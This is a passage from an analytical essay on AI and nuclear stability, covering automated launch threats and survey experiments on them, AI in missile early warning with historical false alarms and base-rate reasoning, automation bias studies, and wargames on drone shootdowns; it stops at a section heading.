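Suppose a government faces a nuclear threat and must either defy it or comply. Let r now stand for the government's estimate of the chance of nuclear use if it defies the threat, and q for its estimate if it complies. Let D be the loss it would suffer from nuclear use, and V the value of what it would give up by complying. Its expected loss is rD if it defies the threat and V + qD if it complies, so it should comply when (r − q)D exceeds V.

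On this reasoning, a threat's leverage depends on the difference between r, the chance of nuclear use if the target defies the threat, and q, the chance if it complies. If D is 100 and V is 10, the target complies only if that difference is more than 10 percentage points. Under human control, r might be 15 per cent and q 3 per cent, a difference of 12 points, so the target would comply. An automated launch system that raised r to 35 per cent and q to 30 per cent would be much more frightening, but the target would defy the threat because the difference would be only 5 points. A system that raised r and q by the same amount would add no leverage.

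When q is zero, this condition is the same as Schelling's formula for the smallest threat that works. Schelling also considers threats whose accidental risk rises with their deliberate risk, like a watchdog more likely to bite passers-by the readier it is to bite intruders. He counts that accidental risk only against whoever makes the threat, which makes sense if the danger is over by the time the target chooses. But a launch system might stay on for weeks after the target had complied, and the target would then have to count the risk too. If q were always 80 per cent of r, making the target comply would require r to be five times as high as with no accidental risk.

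The condition is only a rough guide to real decisions. It assumes that a government weighs average losses, but a frightened leader may care mostly about the worst case. It also gives the target only two choices and leaves out attacking or hacking the launch system.

### The Estonia experiments

No government is known to have publicly switched on an automated launch system and used it to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in the United Kingdom to test whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia five years after the formal end of its war with Ukraine. Estonia belongs to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), so the United Kingdom has a treaty commitment to help defend it.

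In the scenario, Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries. He says Russia will do so immediately at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against its forces in Estonia. Some participants then read that Putin would make the final decision, and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his order to the Russian military. Others read that a computer would make the final decision, with Russian AI systems launching automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In this version, the agencies had confirmed both the order and that the system was on.

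Participants estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which Schwartz and Horowitz treat as a measure of the threat's credibility. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose British participation in missile or air strikes, which measures the threat's effectiveness. Finally, they judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line.

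| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 members of Parliament (MPs) |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Versions compared | One per person | One per person | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on credibility | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Down | No significant change | Support down about 9 points |
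| Effect on perceived risk of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made people less willing to cross Putin's line. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing it under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under the non-automated one. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of the public supported crossing it, depending on which version of the threat they read.

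Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening, raise support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat, even without automation, had pushed opinion close to its limit. Whatever the reason, a government that automated its threat might provoke little more foreign hostility than one that made the same threat without automation.

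The wording of Study 1 was strong, since a real system might let a human override the computer. For Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Automation still raised the threat's credibility and the perceived risk of an accident. Opposition to crossing the line still moved in the expected direction, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that automation makes the public more willing to back down therefore comes from Study 1, which described the loss of human control most starkly.

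The wording may also have exaggerated the perceived risk of accidents. The basic threat concerned attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, while the automated system would fire if it detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. A participant could reasonably have worried that a NATO exercise elsewhere would set it off.

### How members of Parliament reacted

MPs are closer than the general public to the people who would influence a real decision. The MPs in the experiment were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated. If automation had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2 times in 100. But the MPs didn't find the automated threat more credible. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, they put the chance of nuclear use after NATO crossed the line at 39.1 per cent on average with automation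 and 38.5 per cent without it. Their estimates of accidental use were 28.2 and 26.3 per cent, also too close to count as a difference.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs backed down in the face of an automated threat that they found no more believable than a human-controlled one. MPs may have been less certain of their estimate of the threat's credibility when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a machine. They may also have thought it would be easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could point to something unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

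Each MP read both versions, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this is rarely a serious problem. The sample is small but similar to the House of Commons in party membership. In their preprint, they also cite an analysis of 162 comparisons between experiments on the public and on elites, in which the effects almost always went in the same direction. This makes public opinion a more reasonable guide to politicians' views, but these MPs differed from the public on credibility, which automation is supposed to improve.

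*Out of the Loop* also compares explicit nuclear threats with a vaguer warning that participants read first, in which Putin told NATO not to attack his forces but didn't mention nuclear weapons. In Study 1, 35 per cent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after the vague warning. That rose to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, with the human-controlled and automated versions combined. Among MPs, most of the added credibility came without automation. Their average estimate rose from 34.3 per cent after the vague warning to 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under human control, and automation added only another 0.6 points. The explicit threats also came with confirmation from intelligence agencies, so we can't attribute the whole increase to plainer language.

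### Why did people back down?

The compliance condition makes the results of Study 1 harder to explain. Automation raised r by 12.3 points and q by more than 13, so the average difference between them didn't grow and may have shrunk slightly. Schwartz and Horowitz don't make this calculation, which is inferred from their averages. It implies that automation shouldn't have given Putin any more leverage, yet people in Study 1 were less willing to defy him.

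Averages could hide part of the answer, because the condition applies to each person's own estimates, and the people who changed their minds might have been those whose r rose more than their q. But the same puzzle appears in the MPs' results. The difference between their average estimates narrowed from 12.2 points without automation to 10.9 points with it, and support for crossing the line still fell.

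Answers to the accident question may also understate the benefit of backing down. The question covered mistakes that might happen if NATO didn't cross the line, so a participant could have imagined a long standoff, with NATO aircraft patrolling nearby and the Russian system still on. Suppose this participant put the risk of an accident during the standoff at 25 per cent, but thought Putin would switch the system off if NATO gave up on Estonia. The q that matters for the decision might then be only 5 per cent, and fear of an accident would be a good reason to back down, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest it could be. Backing down might lower q even with the system on, if fewer aircraft near the border meant fewer events that the system could mistake for an attack.

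But the scenario didn't include Putin switching the system off. He would have a reason to leave it on as long as Russian troops held Estonia, because NATO might change its mind. If q stays high after the target complies, the target has given up V and still faces the danger.

There is also evidence that people's choices depended on more than the perceived chance of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that credibility accounts for over 25 per cent of automation's effect on willingness to back down in Study 1, which leaves much of the effect unexplained. If automation gives politicians a better excuse for retreating, it lowers V, because part of what they give up by complying is their reputation. If it makes people less sure of their estimates, they may give extra weight to the worst outcome, which the condition does not include. Automated threats might therefore work without being more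 believable, as the results for MPs suggest.

### Proving that the system is on

Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which removed the hardest part of making the threat believable. In a real crisis, the target would have to judge whether the system existed, whether it was on and whether the leader had kept a secret way to stop it. A secret override is especially hard to rule out.

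Inspection is unlikely to settle whether an automated threat is real. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their August 2026 essay that a government would probably not share its launch system's source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schelling noticed the same dilemma much earlier, observing that evidence that proves a threat is real can also help the opponent defeat it. Even published code would prove little unless outsiders could confirm that the machines were running it.

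A government could instead demonstrate the system in a test, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, or announce it publicly so that its leader would lose face by backing down. It could also convey the threat privately. A test would show that the system can work, but not that it is switched on during a particular crisis. The target might learn more from spies or intercepted messages, though a government that was bluffing could try to plant false evidence.

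Falsely claiming to have automated a launch is tempting because the advantage comes from the target's belief, while most of the danger comes from the machine. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of costly signal. But a false claim of automation is a weaker signal than the ones he analyses, because the leader can still back down, with only the embarrassment of breaking a public promise as a deterrent. Fearon's result also depends on how his model treats costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, analyses mobilisation that both costs money and improves the chance of winning a war, and finds that bluffing becomes possible. A target therefore has good reason to doubt an announcement of automation, even one that comes with expensive preparations.

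Doubt about whether the system is on weakens the effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose a target thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the system is on, and would treat the announcement as an ordinary nuclear threat if it were off. The 12.3-point rise in Study 1 would then shrink to about 5 points. The rise in the perceived risk of accidents would shrink in the same proportion, so partial belief wouldn't improve the difference between r and q.

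Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim needn't be fully convincing, because a reasonable chance that it is true might make a government consider backing down. That could well be right when the possible loss is a nuclear attack. But their surveys can't show how much belief is enough, because every participant who read about the automated system also read that it was on. They think a claim would be more believable from a government that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the military. A government caught bluffing would find it harder to convince anyone next time.

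### Would leaders give up control?

Governments' reluctance to give up control makes these claims harder to believe, and might also keep automated threats rare. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) disputes the idea that governments tie their hands to make their threats more effective. He argues that they prefer to keep the flexibility to avoid unwanted wars, and that this helps explain why crises almost never escalate into inadvertent wars.

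Fearon's model suggests that leaders who care mainly about how well a threat works on average might accept automated launch, despite the greater risk of war that comes with tied hands. Reiter expects leaders to care more about being able to escape from the wrong war, and the case for keeping a way out is strongest for nuclear war. The reported Soviet decision against an automatic trigger for Perimeter fits Reiter's view better, though Perimeter was meant for retaliation rather than coercion.

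Leaders generally prefer flexibility, but one who expects to lose power or a war may see less value in keeping options open. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, but that a leader facing defeat on the battlefield might take the risk. If they are right, the governments most likely to use automated threats would be those already in the most dangerous crises.

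### Credible threats can help an aggressor

A more believable nuclear threat can prevent a war by discouraging an invasion, but it can also protect an invader after the invasion has succeeded. A small country could in principle use automated launch to convince an enemy that an invasion would lead to nuclear use. In the Estonia scenario, Putin uses it to keep what he has taken. The compliance condition is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which side is in the right.

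The defender may benefit more. Schwartz and Horowitz note that people tend to be more determined to keep what they have than to gain something new. V would then usually be higher for a government that has to abandon an ally than for one that has to give up a planned conquest, so the same increase in r − q would be more likely to stop the conquest. Scholars also generally agree that it is harder to make a government reverse course in public than to stop it from acting.

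An aggressor can partly avoid this disadvantage by moving first. Once Russian troops are in Estonia, Putin can present his threat as deterrence, because he is telling NATO not to attack. To NATO, it looks like a demand to abandon a treaty commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the threat could fit either description. Pakistan tried something similar without automation in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sceptics of nuclear coercion consider that attempt a failure.

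The danger is greatest if both sides commit themselves. A driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver sees it in time and can still turn. If NATO had already ordered its aircraft to attack when Putin switched on the system, or had promised its own automatic response to a Russian nuclear launch, the threat meant to make NATO back down could instead start a war. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that threatened governments might explicitly promise not to give in, and acknowledge that this could cause escalation. Such promises might discourage an aggressor from relying on automated threats, but only if they were made before the system was switched on.

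## Does AI in warning systems give leaders more time or more false confidence?

An automated launch system is only as reliable as the sensors that trigger it, and a leader who makes the launch decision depends on the same sensors. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it would recognise attacks faster, cause fewer false alarms and give leaders more time to think. Critics fear that leaders would trust it most when it was wrong.

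### How software could save minutes

In *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argue that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, partly by giving leaders a clearer picture of events. Horowitz explains that software that recognised a launch sooner could give a leader back some of the time lost to faster missiles. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. People in a hurry rely more on intuition, so extra minutes might make a rash response to a false warning less likely.

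Lin (2025) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI could also resolve conflicting sensor signals faster. If a satellite signalled a launch but a radar showed nothing, for example, software might immediately check whether a missile would have come into the radar's view yet. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) expect better warning to strengthen deterrence by reducing the risk of a surprise attack.

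These writers all attach conditions. Depp and Scharre want AI combined with human judgement, and Lin discusses the dangers as much as the benefits. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better.

Physics also limits how much time software could save. By General Korobushin's figures, Soviet leaders would have waited about 16 minutes after the satellite warning for radar confirmation. Better software couldn't have removed that wait, because the missiles had to come within the radars' view. It could only have shortened the time people and computers spent interpreting readings they already had.

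### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Oko satellites. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable.

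Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre write that he was suspicious because the number of missiles was oddly low and early-warning radars hadn't picked them up. Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The usual explanation for the error is that the system mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

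By Korobushin's figures, the radars would have needed about a quarter of an hour to confirm a real attack, so Petrov relied mainly on his idea of what an American attack would look like. His idea was sensible but could have been wrong, because an attacker attempting decapitation might fire only a few missiles before the main strike. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is possible, but Petrov had no authority to launch. His superiors would have had to believe the report too, and under the procedure Korobushin described, they would still have been waiting for radar confirmation. The stronger lesson is that Petrov used knowledge the satellite system didn't have. Better software might have recognised the reflections and never raised the alarm, but only if its developers had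 thought to include such reflections in its training.

### Three American alarms

By the usual account, a new American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon on 5 October 1960 and reported a large missile attack. Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. As in Petrov's case, people caught the error by thinking about the political situation.

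The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more like a real attack. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Alarms sounded at several defence sites at about 3 a.m., the news agency UPI (2019) reports. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to other command centres, as designed.

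According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews then went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The group says that six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. It blames a technician who had put a training tape into a working NORAD computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. In both accounts, the fault lay in the computers, and a separate source of data exposed it.

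On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. According to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200, and operators realised that something was wrong. Three days later the computers produced almost the same information. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that staff contained this second warning before it led to a formal threat conference, though some bomber crews started their engines.

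Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". But in a memo quoted by Time magazine, he also wrote that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. His reassurance depends on people noticing that the information is ambiguous. This was easy in June 1980, when the numbers flickered, but harder in 1979, when the data came from a realistic exercise.

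Lin thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data in 1979 would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. A realistic training tape reproduces the readings that a real attack would cause, so recognising the mistake requires information from another source. His conclusion holds if the software receives only the corrupted data, but software with its own connection to the satellites could have detected the mismatch between their data and the tape, perhaps within seconds.

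### How much should a leader believe an alarm?

Suppose a detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, so it need not be 99.9 per cent. If that prior chance is p, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.999p/(0.999p + 0.001(1 − p)).

If the chance of attack were 1 in 10,000 each night, a million nights on watch would include about 100 attacks. The detector would catch almost all of them, but it would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the 1,100 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

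Now suppose that a crisis leads the leader to put the chance of attack at 1 in 100. A million such nights would include 10,000 attacks and about 990 false alarms, so an alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. The detector hasn't changed, but because the leader now thinks an attack is more likely, an alarm that would have seemed a probable malfunction seems a probable attack.

This difference could determine whether a leader launches. In the earlier example of launching on a warning, the threshold was 50 per cent for a leader with no confidence in later retaliation and about 91 per cent for one who was 90 per cent confident of it. The calm-time alarm would lead neither to launch, but the crisis alarm would lead the first to launch and bring the second close to the threshold.

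Believing the alarm is reasonable if the chance of attack really is 1 in 100, but that figure is a guess made by a frightened person with poor information. If fear has made the guess a hundred times too high, the alarm is only 9 per cent likely to be real. Leaders therefore trust the same system most when forces are on alert, which is also when a mistaken launch is easiest to order.

The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, as both sides move forces, hold exercises and probe each other's sensors. If it rose to 2 per cent, an alarm would raise an estimated 1-in-100 chance of attack to about 34 per cent. A leader relying on peacetime test results would still put the chance at 91 per cent.

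Better software only partly solves this problem. A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would give about 100 of them in the million calm nights. But leaders would have more reason to believe each alarm, including the false ones, because it would be 50 per cent likely to be real in calm times and 99 per cent likely in the crisis.

A second sensor helps much more, provided its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's. If an equally good second detector also raises the alarm on a calm night, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 to 99 per cent. If it stays silent, the chance falls back to 1 in 10,000. The United States uses this method when it checks satellite warnings against radar, a practice Depp and Scharre call dual phenomenology.

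Depp and Scharre also ask whether the United States should require two independent algorithms, trained on different data. That would guard against a flaw in either algorithm. But two algorithms that read the same satellite feed can't replace a second sensor, because a false reading would reach both.

### RYaN and the forecast of an attack

The Soviet Union also tried to use computers to estimate how likely an American attack was. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a programme to spot preparations for an attack long before any missile took off. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad watched for signs such as lights on late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood banks. In Moscow, a computer model reportedly weighed some 40,000 pieces of information to score Soviet strength relative to American strength.

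The model could be no more reliable than the reports it used. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent alarming information they didn't believe because Moscow had asked for it. Moscow then took the reports as evidence and asked for more. Adding up such reports by computer would have made the operators' fears look like objective measurements.

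The Soviet forecasting programme RYaN was running when Petrov's satellite alarm came, though the usual accounts of that night don't connect the two. The combination is dangerous because a forecast that overstates the risk of attack makes a false alarm more convincing. If a forecasting programme persuades leaders that the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will think the next false satellite alarm is 91 per cent likely to be a real attack, even if the satellites are no less reliable than before.

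American officials seem to have underestimated how frightened Soviet leaders were. A secret 1990 report by a presidential advisory board concluded that in 1983 the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). A modern version of RYaN could use machine learning or language models to read far more material than KGB officers did, but that wouldn't correct reports written to please headquarters.

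### What the software would have to learn

Governments regularly test missiles and launch satellites, so developers can use real recordings to teach software what a rising rocket looks like. They have no comparable record of real nuclear attacks, so the software might become good at recognising a launch but remain poor at judging whether a war has begun.

Lin similarly considers AI less risky where people can check its output against a clear truth, and calls tasks such as judging an enemy's intentions inherently risky. Depp and Scharre show how easily a system's wording can blur the difference between detecting an activity and judging its intent. An algorithm trained to detect the fuelling of a missile could label its finding "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that might be wrong, whereas "fueling" describes what the sensor detected and might lead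 an analyst to look for more evidence.

An enemy or a third party could also deceive ("spoof") the software. Horowitz lists spoofing and hacking among the weaknesses of AI-based warning. A nuclear-armed rival would have little reason to fake an attack, since doing so might provoke a real strike on its own cities, but a third party might not be deterred by that risk. A rival planning a first strike would have more reason to hide its missiles from the software. Even the suspicion that this was possible could do harm, because leaders would be less reassured by an absence of warnings and might be less willing to wait.

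Operators would also find the software's conclusions hard to check because of the black-box problem. Lin adds that machine learning alone can detect that a pattern of readings resembles an attack, but can't identify what caused the readings.

During the false alarm of June 1980, operators could see the number of missiles jump about, which was a clue that something was wrong. A program that reduced the same data to a single confidence score might have hidden that clue, although well-designed software, or even a simple rule, could treat such a jump as a sign of a fault. Depp and Scharre ask whether operators should see the underlying data as well as the algorithm's conclusion, and the 1980 alarm is a good reason to show it to them.

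### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could defeat the purpose of having a person like Petrov on duty. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, with people in the loop both times. Depp and Scharre write that the operators didn't fully understand their highly automated systems and weren't effectively in control.

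*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how people respond to such advice by surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

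After most answers, participants received a suggestion from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then change their answer. In a random share of rounds, they received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

Overall, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In the statistical model, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

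The switching rate is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it counts people who accepted good advice as well as bad. By design, the advice was wrong about as often as it was right, and participants had no way to know this. They also found the task hard, averaging only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, without time pressure, which is barely better than guessing. Someone that unsure of an answer has little reason to defend it, though a trained warning officer should have more.

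*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the earlier public sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The analysis of bad advice covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer.

| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
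| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Average accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of wrong-advice rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain this, though they say they can't prove it. The difference remained after they adjusted for accuracy in practice, so the cadets' greater skill at the task probably doesn't account for all of it.

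The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, though Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-judged trust. Officers who have learned to respect testing could trust a warning system too much if it passed tests based on unrealistic simulations.

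The finding that both groups often rejected correct advice is less secure. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Yet they report 1,592 rounds for the public sample, about as many as we would expect without that restriction. Each of the 702 participants had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 45 per cent of rounds, so there would have been about 1,580 easier rounds with advice. Some of the apparent rejections may therefore come from people whose first answer already matched the AI's.

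Distrust of machines can be dangerous too. Kahn and colleagues point to the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but that the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. A person in the loop can calm a crisis, as Petrov did by overruling a machine that reported an attack, but can also inflame one by rejecting a correct reading, as the Vincennes crew did.

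Neither experiment shows how an officer would act with millions of lives at stake, because the participants were identifying pictures and faced no consequences for mistakes. The experiments also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they missed a threat because the machine gave no warning. The results do suggest that training can reduce automation bias. That is encouraging about warning crews, whom governments can choose and train, but less so about political leaders, who may have little practice with the system.

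### Trust over time

Horowitz proposes a model of how trust in a technology changes. At first, excitement exceeds the technology's performance, and users suffer from automation bias. Disappointments or accidents then reduce their trust while the technology keeps improving, which leaves a "trust gap" in which they rely on it too little. With more knowledge and experience, their expectations eventually match what it can do, a stage Horowitz calls calibration.

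The model helps explain how optimists and pessimists could both be right about AI in early warning. In the first stage, a government might rely on poor software and believe a false alarm, while in the second it might ignore good software that could have exposed one. As an example of a trust gap, Horowitz cites the American Civil War, when Union generals were slow to adopt repeating and breech-loading rifles that already worked. He adds that slightly too much distrust could be useful in missile warning because it would help guard against automation bias.

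Horowitz presents the model as a simplified sketch and says that some technologies don't go through this hype cycle. His experiment with Kahn supports the model only loosely. In the experiment, reliance on AI peaked among people with some background in AI, whereas the model has people most overconfident at the start. The experiment also compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how anyone's trust changes over time.

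Crews may find it especially hard to learn how far to trust a nuclear warning system. Drivers learn how far to trust a navigation app because it sometimes sends them the wrong way. Warning crews see rocket tests and the occasional false alarm, but they never see how the system performs in a real nuclear attack. Long periods without a mistake could also make them complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A government could insert realistic false alarms into training to keep crews sceptical, though the 1979 incident shows why it would have to keep the exercise off the computers used for real warnings.

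### Where would the saved minutes go?

Even accurate software helps a leader deliberate only if the leader gets the time it saves. Even a small saving could matter. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, who took the call, told Carter's national security adviser that it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Two more minutes would have extended that time by at least 40 percent.

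But armed forces often use faster software to do more, or to do the same work with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven, an American system that helps identify targets. With it, 20 people in an Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period, so the time that AI saved in targeting seems to have gone largely into a faster campaign.

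Nuclear warning is different because a leader facing one possible attack has no queue of targets to work through. Still, a government could use the time AI saves to add steps to the procedure, accept a later first warning, or cut the number of watch officers. Horowitz fears that such cuts might happen if a government trusted the software completely. Rivals could also reduce the time gained by building faster missiles, and a fast conventional war could leave leaders with less attention to spare.

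Faster warnings might bring more false alarms to the leader. On 6 June 1980, staff recognised the false alarm and stopped it at a low level. If software had sent the same data straight to the president's advisers within seconds, the advisers would have had more minutes before the supposed impact, but staff would not have checked the data first. A government that wanted to use the extra time for deliberation could, for example, require a report from a second sensor before anyone recommended a launch.

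How much the extra minutes matter also depends on a government's weapons. Lin observes that a country without land-based missiles in fixed silos would have less to fear from a false alarm. A leader who can rely on hidden submarines may be able to wait for hours, so two extra minutes change little. Two minutes could matter a great deal to a leader who expects to lose most of the country's missiles on the ground, but such a leader is also the most likely to launch in response to a false alarm.

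## Do uncrewed forces give leaders safer ways to act and to back down?

Much of a crisis happens before any missile warning. Governments send patrols and stage shows of force, and their forces sometimes shoot at each other. After each incident, leaders can escalate or let it pass. Uncrewed vehicles might make it easier to let an incident pass, because a government that loses one has no dead or captured crew to answer for. The evidence for this comes mainly from conventional drones.

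### Why losing a drone might matter less

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, explains such contrasts by what he calls remote-controlled restraint. Governments retaliate partly to prevent the next attack, by destroying the weapons responsible or showing that attackers will be punished. They also retaliate out of anger, which makes people accept more risk. He argues that losing a machine weakens both motives. Governments can also keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about a dead or imprisoned pilot.

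The two Turkish incidents aren't a clean test, because the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, which may partly explain its reaction. The death of a crew also doesn't always bring retaliation. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large force to the region, but President Richard Nixon didn't order a strike. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot. President John F. Kennedy didn't retaliate, though he said the United States should destroy the missile sites if they fired on more planes.

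### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested his idea in autumn 2017 with wargames that he first described in *Game of Drones* (2019). He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing an American planning cell at an air operations centre. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a scripted incident and faced no opposing team.

The scenario concerned two fictional countries, an American ally called Dakastan and its hostile neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

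| | Predator drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed MC-12 lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a military recovery operation | 1, only if it was easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The discussions fit both parts of the theory. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said the gloves were off. But most of the talk was about preventing further attacks.

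Lin-Greenberg accepts that seven teams are too few for a proper statistical analysis. But all three teams that read the crewed version recommended strikes, and none of the other four did. If those three would have recommended strikes whichever version they read, the chance that all of them would have received the crewed version is 1 in 35. This calculation isn't Lin-Greenberg's, and it doesn't show whether other kinds of players would behave the same way.

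He also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar shootdown. They chose among no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force and a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot survived, either as a captive or after a rescue, so deaths can't be the whole explanation.

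Cost could be part of the reason. An MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the United States retire its older drones. Elected leaders might also respond differently from officers because they have to consider public opinion.

The drone teams didn't ignore the loss completely. One moved later flights away from the border. Another planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would have put pilots back in danger, and the threat would have made a second shootdown harder to ignore.

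### The Global Hawk

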